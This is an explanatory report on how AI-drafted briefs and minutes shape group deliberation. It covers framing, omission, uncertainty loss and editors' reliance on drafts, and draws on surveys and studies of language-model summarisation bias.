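# How AI-drafted summaries shape group deliberation and decisions

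## What briefs and summaries do in group decisions

An AI-drafted summary is a memo, brief, recap or set of minutes first drafted by a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot), even if a person later edited it. Committees, boards, councils and project teams increasingly work from such texts. These groups relied on summaries long before AI because their members rarely have time to read everything relevant to a decision, so whoever wrote the summary had some influence on the outcome.

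Suppose a council committee of nine has to decide whether to renew a home care contract. The 340-page file consists of an inspection report, a consultant's financial forecast, a legal opinion and 1,100 responses to a public consultation. A council officer gives the whole file to a language model, asks for a two-page summary, spends twenty minutes tidying it and sends it to the committee the evening before the meeting. Nobody at the meeting, including the officer, has read the full file. The committee votes eight to one to renew the contract.

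Real boards often read the way the invented committee does. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), sets out Justice Michael Lee's remarks on the practice in *ASIC v Bekier*, the Federal Court case that Australia's corporate regulator brought against former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment. Lee observed that board papers were once "a modest bundle" but now pile executive summaries on top of summaries of summaries. Directors cope by reading what looks central, scanning what looks material, and assuming that someone would have flagged anything truly alarming. The events at Star predate ChatGPT, so this dependence on summaries did not come from AI. But Lee added that it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors now use AI informally to prepare for meetings.

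### The path from source to record

An AI-drafted summary passes through six steps, and its content can shift at any of them.

1. Source material: someone decides which documents the model gets. Sometimes the software decides. Copilot retrieves only files that the user has permission to open, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a report on a British trial with 20,000 officials. Two officials who make the same request can therefore get summaries of different material.
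2. Model draft: the model turns the material into two pages.
3. Human edit: the officer corrects, cuts and rewords, or just fixes the headings. Some tools have functions for this step. British councils have tried out a government tool named Minute, which turns meetings into notes and helps staff correct them, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Councils to use AI for preparing meeting minutes*.
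4. Reading: each member reads the brief alone, usually fast.
5. Discussion: members talk, and the brief is the one thing they have all read, which matters because facts that more members know tend to weigh more in a group's judgment (the common-knowledge effect).
6. Record: someone, or another model, writes the minutes, and these become source material for the next decision. Design matters here too. Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, built two AI recaps of the same work meetings, one a list of highlights and the other a structured set of minutes. Their seven users at Microsoft found each valuable in different contexts.

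The new step is the model's draft. A language model writes a summary as it writes anything else, one small piece of text at a time. Given the instruction, the source and the text so far, it computes how likely each possible next piece is. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The likelihoods come from training on a very large amount of text, followed by training in which developers reward answers that people or other models rate highly. The draft therefore follows learned habits about what a good brief looks like, such as what goes at the top, how many options to list and how much doubt to leave in. Many current models also work through intermediate notes before they answer, and they can check a draft against the source, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the draft ranks the facts by their importance to this committee.

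When there is a large store of documents, Copilot usually searches it for material relevant to the request first. The model writes from the results, so a passage that the search misses can't appear in the brief. Participants in the British trial found that Copilot's agents had difficulty identifying the exact documents behind an answer when the source was a shared folder. Policy teams reported trouble with nuance and with sources that contained several contrasting opinions, as committee files tend to do. These are users' impressions of a tool from late 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

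### Framing, anchoring and agenda-setting

Framing is the choice of what to include, what to stress and what to call things. It can change a judgment without changing a single fact. Say that 264 of the 1,100 consultation responses, or 24 per cent, mention a missed visit by a carer, and the brief has "some respondents raised concerns about reliability". That sentence is true, and it leaves a quite different impression from "one response in four reported a missed visit". (Invented facts are another kind of fault, such as the football match that never took place but reached a safety committee through West Midlands Police's use of Copilot. A reader can catch one of those by looking it up.)

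Anchoring is the pull of a first number or position on later estimates. It can happen even when people try to judge independently, and even when the number is right. If the brief puts the saving from renewal at £400,000, a sceptical member is more likely to argue for £300,000 than for £50,000.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues and options a group considers, rather than which one it chooses. For example, a brief might offer a council committee two options for a service, renewing the contract or putting it out to tender. The committee never discusses or votes on a proposal on page 212 of the file for the council to run the service itself, because the brief leaves it out.

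These effects call for different kinds of evidence. A careful reader can find the missing 24 per cent by comparing the brief with the file. That comparison will not reveal an anchor, because the figure may match its source exactly, and the effect shows only in the estimates people make afterwards. A missing option is hard to spot because nothing on the page draws attention to it.

### Uncertainty absorption

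The £400,000 in the brief came from a consultant's forecast that gave a range of £150,000 to £650,000, depending on how many carers leave. The brief left out the range. In *Organizations* (1958), the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this loss of doubt "uncertainty absorption". It happens when an organisation passes on conclusions instead of the evidence behind them.

Someone close to the evidence draws an inference from it and passes on the inference without the evidence. The next person treats it as a fact, combines it with other such facts and draws a further inference. Some doubt is lost at each handover, even though nobody lies. A reader at the end of the chain cannot check the reasoning without the evidence, and can only decide how far to trust the writer. Influence therefore goes to the people who draw conclusions from the evidence, whatever their rank, and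 a junior analyst who writes the brief may affect the vote more than some of the people voting.

None of this needs a computer, and much of it is useful. A committee that re-examined all 340 pages for every contract would decide very little, so it relies on an officer to brief it. Using a language model plausibly changes whether anyone remembers the doubt. An officer who has read the forecast can tell the committee that the £400,000 figure is not very solid, but one who has read only the model's draft doesn't know. The officer could ask the model and might well get the range, but only if someone thinks to ask.

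It may help if the model reports uncertainty better. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of how uncertainty passes through systems built on language models, separates the effect on individual users from the effect on institutions. Research has shown that the wording and visual display of uncertainty affect how much people rely on an output. The review calls the evidence on what institutions do with such signals "thinner still".

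March and Simon's idea has been very influential as part of a larger theory. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) puts citations of *Organizations* at more than 29,000. Its text analysis also shows that the book gave relatively little attention to group dynamics. The book gives a good reason to expect the writer of a summary to have influence, but it doesn't measure how much of that influence remains after a group discussion.

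### How common AI-drafted summaries are

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 measure how many people use AI, and sometimes what they use it for, but not how many briefs began as a model's draft. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about committees.

The most detailed figures for officials are British. Otto and Donaghy (2026), in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for public-service managers and professionals, in August and September 2025. Sixty-three per cent had used AI themselves. Among those who had come across AI at work, 75 per cent cited document and information processing as a use, 65 per cent meeting management and collaboration, and 55 per cent writing. These percentages cover uses that respondents had encountered, which is a broader measure than weekly use. The Copilot trial measured how often officials used the tool. Of those who answered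 the Government Digital Service's survey, 34 per cent used it daily in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat program, and 25 per cent used it daily in Word. Their employers had given them licences, so these figures are little guide to general adoption.

In the official Civil Service People Survey, about a quarter of civil servants said AI saved them at least an hour a week, but the share was 57 per cent at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and around 22 per cent at the tax and welfare departments, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. The article attributes the gap partly to the type of work, since policy and analytical jobs are easier to support with AI. Those are also the jobs in which people write briefs. In the United States, 43 per cent of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in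 late 2025, and 21 per cent used it frequently, according to Gallup polling reported in Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*.

The evidence on local government is less clear. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) reports that 95 per cent of responding councils were using or exploring AI, but only a third of councils responded. The most common area, at 84 per cent, was corporate functions, which includes meeting minutes as well as procurement, finance and cyber security. According to the Association's *Community led innovation in local government*, 22 councils took part in the Minute pilot, so at least that many have used AI for notes.

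The most pertinent survey covers company directors, but its sample is also the most skewed. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) reports 777 usable responses from Norwegian board members, collected in January and February 2026. Of the 513 who answered the question about uses in board work, 40 per cent used AI to pre-read or summarise board papers, 39 per cent to take notes, 32 per cent to prepare agendas and 32 per cent to draft minutes. Respondents volunteered, more than half used AI daily, and the researchers call the results an upper bound. They produced the study jointly with Orgbrain, which sells board software with an AI minute-drafter.

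An American survey by the Society for Corporate Governance and Deloitte asked corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and similar staff, whose job is to handle the board's papers, whether their boards had used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), 71 per cent of the 73 public-company respondents did not know.

*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, by Andy Kemp of the polling firm Gallup, reports that 52 per cent of American employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, but only 15 per cent used it daily. Writing and editing was the most common purpose, at 51 per cent of users. Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2025 covered summarising more directly. It found that 42 per cent of those who used AI at work used it to consolidate information (HR Grapevine, 2025), while only 12 per cent used meeting assistants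 or transcription tools. The 12 per cent figure comes from a table reposted by a blog, Mr Branding (2025), though the table's other entries match Gallup's own page. Since 45 per cent of employees used AI at all in that quarter, roughly one employee in five used it to consolidate information and one in twenty used the meeting or transcription tools. The lower figure probably misses some people, because a worker who pastes a transcript into ChatGPT may well count as a chatbot user.

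### Three claims to test

The idea that AI-drafted summaries shape group decisions combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own: that the model's summary frames the material differently from its source, that this difference influences the group, and that the group does not notice it.

To test for a difference in framing, researchers can compare an AI-drafted summary with its source and record which facts it omits, which it moves to the top and which hedges it drops. Every summary omits something, so it is fairer to compare it with a competent person's summary of the same file and look for a consistent slant. If a hundred officers each slant their briefs in their own way, the slants may partly cancel out across a hundred committees, but they won't if the officers all use the same model and it has a habitual slant.

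Testing whether the difference between summaries influences the group requires experiments that give several groups the same task but different summaries. Experiments on people who read alone are far more common, but they don't show how discussion changes a summary's effect. Discussion might correct the brief, for example if a member whose mother uses the service brings up the missed visits. It might also reinforce the brief's framing, since all nine members have read the same two pages.

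Members can know that a model drafted a text without seeing where its framing departs from the source. Deloitte's 71 per cent bears only on whether they know a model drafted it. A committee could read "drafted with AI" at the top of every brief and still not know that the consultant's forecast was a range. Testing whether members notice the framing requires comparing what they believe influenced them with the shift that the experimenters measured. This matters in practice because a committee that suspects its brief can ask for the range or for the material on page 212.

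## What a language model changes when it summarises

A language model can make factual errors when it summarises, such as writing 41 missed visits where the inspection report has 14. It can also change its source a good deal without writing a false sentence, by leaving things out, giving extra weight to whatever came first, altering the tone, making a claim broader than the evidence for it, or turning a disagreement into a near-consensus.

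In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) rate meeting summaries separately for omission and for hallucination, the usual name for content that a model has made up.

### Omission and the order of the material

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, looked for patterns in what five language models left out or got wrong when they summarised European Parliament debates. They compared what each summary attributed to a speaker with that speaker's original speech. They counted points missing from the summary as omissions and points the speaker never made as misrepresentations. Standard automatic scores don't separate these errors because they compare the overall content of the two texts, so a summary that reports a speaker's opposition as support can still score well.

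All five models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and represented left-of-centre parties better than others. The gap between parties came mainly from leaving out more of what the other parties said, and much less from misquoting them.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested whether the order of source documents affects a model's summary. Ma grouped 120 American news articles about abortion into 40 sets of three, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set six times, once for each possible order, with an instruction to write a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. A program then measured how close each summary was in meaning to each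 of its three articles. Summaries were closer to an article when it came first than when it came second or third, with no difference between second and third place.

The effect was modest. Position accounted for about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in the similarity scores, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect. Still, hardly anyone considers this effect when ordering a committee file. If the officer uploads the consultant's forecast first because its file name begins with an A, the brief may lean slightly towards the forecast.

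Telling the model to be fair doesn't seem to help much. Cunningham and colleagues instructed models to give all speakers equal attention, and it made no difference. Splitting the job into steps did help. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings (the issue, the speaker's position, the argument, any proposal), then combined the results. This reduced the order effect in all five models, though the gaps between parties and between languages remained.

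Kirstein and colleagues did something similar for meetings. Their system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, extracts individual facts from the transcript, scores each for relevance and writes the summary from those that score well. Omission and hallucination each fell by about two points on a five-point scale of severity. But the system also ranks decisions above background, keeps only about 40 per cent of the facts, and filters out "OK"s and "Mm-hmm"s along with hedged remarks such as "Maybe we should...", which may be the only sign of a committee member's doubt.

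### Altered tone

A language model's summary can lose a reporter's judgment while describing the same event. For example, a local newspaper might report that a care company "abandoned" its clients, and the summary might describe the company as "withdrawing from the contract". *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) proposes a way of summarising news that keeps more of the journalists' morally charged words. Models also add judgments. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compare two summaries of a BBC article about mislabelled meat in South Africa, both compatible with the facts. The human-written summary lists the animals (donkey, water buffalo and goat) and attributes the finding to a study, while the model's summary says the country has been "hit by a growing scandal".

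Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, put a number on such shifts. A language model labels each source text as positive, negative or neutral, then labels the summary in the same way. The framing-change score is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of their source:

framing change = summaries with a different label from their source ÷ all summaries

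This covers only sentiment, which is one part of framing. A brief that changed "one response in four reported a missed visit" to "some respondents raised concerns" might well keep the same sentiment label.

They also measure primacy, the extra weight a summary gives to the beginning of its source. They divide each source into three equal parts and use a program to turn each part and the summary into lists of numbers representing their meaning. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score of at most 1. A summary shows primacy by this measure if its similarity score with the first third of the source is more than 0.05 higher than its score with the middle third.

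On average across the models in the study, framing changed in 26.42 per cent of cases and primacy appeared in 10.12 per cent. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks down the results for four models. The texts were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

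| Model | Framing change, reviews | Framing change, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

Three models changed the label in 14.5 to 16 per cent of the reviews, while Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, did so in 34.5 per cent. On the interviews, Phi-3-mini differed little from the other models. Most of the changes were towards neutral. Phi-3-mini changed 21.2 per cent of all the reviews from positive to neutral, which accounts for most of its 34.5 per cent. In the interviews the most common change was from negative to neutral, though 7 to 9 per cent of the summaries went from neutral to negative. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, never above 4 per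 cent and usually far below that.

A summary can get a different label from the original text without distorting it. The study includes a long review of a tablet computer by someone who likes the apps and the wallpaper, complains about the storage, the battery and the speakers, and is sending the tablet back. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and its summary as negative. But the summary includes the good points, the complaints and the return, and plenty of people would call the original negative too. With only three labels, a small change to a text near a boundary can change its label.

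The models are also a weak guide to the tools that officials now use. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists the six in the published study: GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models, most of them small. (The researchers also found that people were more willing to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review.)

### Claims broader than the source

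Scientific findings apply within limits, such as a particular group of patients, a dose or a period of time. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models keep these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, and checked them for three ways of broadening a claim. A model may drop the numbers or the group, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general. It may change past tense to present, so that a finding that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats in one trial becomes a claim that it "does not" cause them. Or it may turn a description into a recommendation.

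In one of the original texts, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. In the summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3, which omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

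Broadening a claim is close to factual error, though the broader claim may be true. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't try to judge that, and compared each summary only with its source. The reader loses the limit that the original researchers put on their conclusion, much as the home care committee lost the consultant's range.

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The number rose to 41 in summaries by ChatGPT-4.5, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee stress that Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries, almost as many as ChatGPT-4.5, and only just missed the threshold for statistical significance. The rarest change was turning a description into a recommendation. The four older models did this in 1.5 to 3 per cent of cases when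 given a plain request for a summary, which is reassuring for committees worried about summaries that add recommendations.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made their summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek went from 46 broad summaries to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. Nobody has a good explanation for these results yet. Alessa and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to omit any of the text. Its primacy score on the Amazon reviews rose from 7 to 22.9 per cent. An officer who adds "be accurate and balanced" to a request therefore can't assume that the instruction has helped.

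### Disagreement smoothed into consensus

Policy teams in the British Copilot trial had complained that the tool handled contrasting opinions badly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests for this problem with a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 Americans wrote their opinion, making 3,000 in all. Five models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for use in policy.

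The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 0.48 is too low to trust a single prediction, but the predictions are useful for comparing averages over hundreds of opinions.

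To find out how minority views fare, the researchers gathered 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives. They also asked respondents whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not their writers thought so, and found average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they split the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

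Hardly any opinions were both unusual and written by someone who felt outnumbered. People who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly and said fairly common things, such as that they weren't sure and that more data was needed. Most people with unusual opinions didn't know their opinions were unusual, including one who thought that tariffs would restart a conversation about race.

A gap of 0.08 is roughly 0.6 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale. It is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models tested. But the other gaps in the study are at most half as large. Some shortfall is also unavoidable, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions can't include every unusual one. Models wrote all the summaries, so the results can't show whether a person would have done better.

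### Two true summaries of 100 responses

Suppose the council consults on closing Mill Lane to cars at the start and end of the school day. Of the 100 responses, 70 are in favour, 20 are against, and 10 propose keeping the road open and adding a staffed crossing. Of the 70 supporters, 28 agree only if residents and disabled drivers are exempt, but the proposal has no exemptions. Of the 15 respondents who live on the lane, 12 are against the closure and 3 are for it. The head teacher is one of the 10 who want a crossing.

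The officer asks a model for about 150 words. Here is one possible result, and the responses bear out every sentence in it:

> The consultation on closing Mill Lane to cars at school times received 100 responses, and a large majority, 70, supported the proposal. Their most common reason was the safety of children who walk or cycle to school, and many also expected cleaner air at the school gate. Several parents described near misses on the lane in the past year. Supporters came from across the area and included some people who live on the lane itself. Some respondents raised concerns, chiefly about deliveries and about traffic moving to neighbouring streets. A few suggested other ways to make the road safer. Some supporters also asked for exemptions for certain groups of drivers, which officers could consider when they draw up the detailed scheme. Both supporters and opponents wanted children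 to get to school safely.

The responses bear out this one just as well:

> Respondents disagreed about closing Mill Lane to cars at school times. Of the 15 respondents who live on the lane, 12 opposed the closure because they expected it to push traffic onto neighbouring streets and make deliveries and carers' visits harder. Eight other respondents objected. Another ten, including the school's head teacher, proposed a staffed crossing instead, with the road left open, which they thought would protect children without cutting off residents. Seventy of the 100 respondents supported a closure, mainly for the safety of children walking to school. However, 28 of these made their support conditional on exemptions for residents and disabled drivers, and the proposal contains none. Fewer than half of respondents, 42 of 100, supported the closure as the council has proposed it.

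A committee would probably approve the closure after reading the first summary and send the scheme back after reading the second. The first summary uses "some" for both the 20 opponents and the 28 conditional supporters. It replaces the crossing with "other ways to make the road safer", so nobody could propose the crossing from the brief alone, and its last sentence is about the only point on which everybody agreed. The second summary opens with the people who live on the lane and doesn't mention the 70 supporters until after the halfway point. It ends with the figure 42, which is correct but doesn't appear in any of the responses.

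The right summary depends on what the committee has to decide. Dividing the space in proportion to the number of responses would give the supporters 105 words, the opponents 30 and the crossing 15. Fifteen words are enough to name the crossing but not to make a case for it. That seems about right if the committee wants to know how popular the closure is. If it wants to find the best way to protect the children, the crossing deserves more room, because the merit of an idea doesn't depend on how many people thought of it. A request to "summarise these responses" doesn't specify the committee's purpose, so the model has to guess it.

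### Human summarisers and newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but none of the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

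Pastorino and Moosavi compared summaries from 27 systems with the human-written one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a recognisable interpretation, such as a "growing scandal". They used three OpenAI models to classify each summary by vote, then corrected the totals using 320 summaries that experts had labelled. By this count, the human writers framed about 53 per cent of political stories and 31 per cent of those on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often exceeded these rates, and nearly all of them did on politics. Models with extra training on BBC summaries framed stories less often, which suggests that framing depends on training and that developers could change it.

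Both comparisons set the models against people who summarise for a living. A council officer with only twenty minutes to summarise a 340-page file might well do worse than the models.

Most of the models in these tests are now out of date. The models committees use today are far more capable and probably make fewer plain mistakes. It is less clear whether their emphasis is also better, and the evidence differs by type of fault.

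The effect of order may depend more on the material than on the age of the model. In the DeliberationBank tests of 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the order of the opinions made no meaningful difference. One of the 18 was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had leaned towards the first article in Ma's experiment. The results may differ because one short comment among hundreds perhaps has less influence on a summary than the first of three long articles. Working in steps reduces the effect, so the intermediate notes that many current models make may help.

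Broadening mostly got worse from one generation to the next, at least up to early 2025. On the medical abstracts, the number of broad summaries rose from 51 to 89 for Meta's models, and from 19 to 31 and then 40 for Claude. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 50 with GPT-4 Turbo to 65 with ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident statements to careful ones. If so, making models more capable won't fix the problem by itself.

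The 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, still underrepresented minority opinions. The closest measurement for the 2026 models is of how they rank products. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on documents that gave the same products the same specifications but used different persuasive techniques. The wording changed every model's rankings. Summarising is a different task, but a committee's file also contains documents by people who want a particular result, such as the care company's report on its own performance. The wording of that report may carry over into the brief.

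## How an AI draft influences the person who edits it

The council officer in the home care example spends twenty minutes on the model's two pages before the committee sees them. This is the obvious time to restore the consultant's missing range or replace a vague "some respondents" with a number. Whether that happens depends on how much of the draft the officer changes and whether the draft has already changed the officer's mind about the contract. People have less reason to look for faults in a text that has persuaded them.

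### How much of a draft survives

People with little at stake hardly edit an AI draft at all. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the participant's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. Participants had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time, usually in minor ways. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred the AI version to their own paragraph, usually because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

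Studies of clinicians show that professionals often edit far more. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in the Netherlands answered 919 messages with an AI draft available. They started from the draft in 58 per cent of cases and from a blank page in the rest. Only about a quarter of all their replies used more than a tenth of the suggested text. One draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks, added some sympathy and explained what would happen if the result was high. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, also reports that clinicians in real pilots seldom used them and nearly always had to edit them.

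Doctors leave much more of the draft in place when they edit consultation notes than when they edit replies to patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers software that listens to the consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 15 per cent of the notes exactly as they were. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent of words changed. The software's vendor supplied these figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. A committee brief is probably more like the note than the reply, because a doctor can answer a patient from scratch in a few sentences, but an officer who discards the draft has to go back to 340 pages.

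Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, describe a physician who cut a 103-word draft to 59 words. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians in Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples kept the pleasantries and edited the substance. With drafts available, physicians spent longer reading and no less time replying. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians frequently replaced definite statements about a diagnosis or a cause with more qualified ones. This is the reverse of uncertainty absorption, because the editor restores doubt that the draft left out.

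These clinicians had been in the room with the patient, which gave them an advantage over an officer who has read only the model's draft. But omissions are a problem even for people who know the case. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, but that omissions may be particularly hard to catch.

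### Changing the words but keeping the points

The share of words an editor changes is a poor measure of how much of the draft's content remains. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) follows one professional who used a system's draft to answer the technical and pricing questions on a form. Only 7.9 per cent of the system's text survived word for word in the submitted document. This count misses every point the professional kept but rephrased.

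Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, counted points instead of words. Thirteen climate scientists wrote a report on whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic, is stable. A tool built on Google's Gemini produced the first outline and the first full draft, and the scientists then worked through 104 versions in about 46 hours. The researchers matched each sentence of the draft to sentences in the final report that expressed the same theme, and calculated two shares:

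retention = draft sentences with a match in the final report ÷ all draft sentences = 123 ÷ 131 = 93.9%

intervention = final sentences with no match in the draft ÷ all final sentences = 168 ÷ 288 = 58.3%

The scientists contributed most of the final report, and nearly every point in the draft was still in it. They kept even more of the outline, where 81 of the model's 82 sentences had a match in the final version.

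Even a sentence matched to one in the draft could have a different meaning after editing. The scientists contradicted the draft's statement that there was "full scientific consensus" on the weakening of the currents, and they lowered the stated confidence that humans had caused it from medium to low. They also added recent studies that conflicted with the draft's simple account. A committee would want an editor to make such corrections, but these scientists could judge the literature for themselves.

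The scientists may have kept so much of the draft because it made points they would have made anyway, so high retention doesn't prove that the draft constrained them. The study had no comparison group working without a draft, which would have helped to settle this. In a survey afterwards, four of the thirteen scientists agreed that anchoring was a concern, three disagreed and six were neutral. People are poor judges of whether something has anchored them, so these answers are weak evidence either way.

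*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) compared people who wrote with and without an AI assistant. In its experiments, 200 people wrote a short story and 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of the people on each task wrote alone, and half could use an assistant running on a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5 however they liked. Most of those with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft (91 per cent for the stories and 83 per cent for the pitches). The researchers then used several programs to measure how similar the texts in each group were to one another.

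The first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. Participants revised them heavily. On measures of meaning and style, the first drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another than the final texts were. But the final texts were still more alike than those by people who had written alone, and the difference was significant in 19 of 28 comparisons. The final stories were almost no more alike in wording than those written alone, but they were still more alike in narrative structure and style.

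Rewards also affected how much of the AI's text participants used. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality. Among those who wrote pitches with the assistant, the median writer in the quality group took 87 per cent of the text from the AI, measured in three-word sequences, compared with 67 per cent in the originality group. The originality group's pitches were also more varied, though still less so than those by people working alone. Hardly any council rewards an officer for an original brief, so the quality group is the better guide for councils. Participants who relied heavily on the AI's text also tended to have more experience with AI, which suggests that practice alone doesn't make people more independent of the draft.

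Two good briefs on the same file ought to resemble each other, so similarity isn't a fault in a summary as it may be in a story. It becomes a problem if theummaries share the model's habitual slant, and these results suggest that editing would remove only part of that slant.

### Whether the editor's own opinion moves

The best evidence on how AI text affects a writer's opinions comes from autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model secretly instructed to argue one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared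 with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on more contentious topics in two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis later.

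In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another could press the tab key to insert suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed a question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

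Participants with the autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes) with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average shift of half a point is equivalent to every second person moving one step. That could matter for people near the middle, but it wouldn't turn a firm opponent into a supporter. The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

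The shift in favour of testing appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who didn't accept a single suggestion. Any initial difference between these people and the other participants probably doesn't explain the result. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the group that accepted nothing contained a larger share of opponents of testing than the rest, which would make the shift harder to detect.

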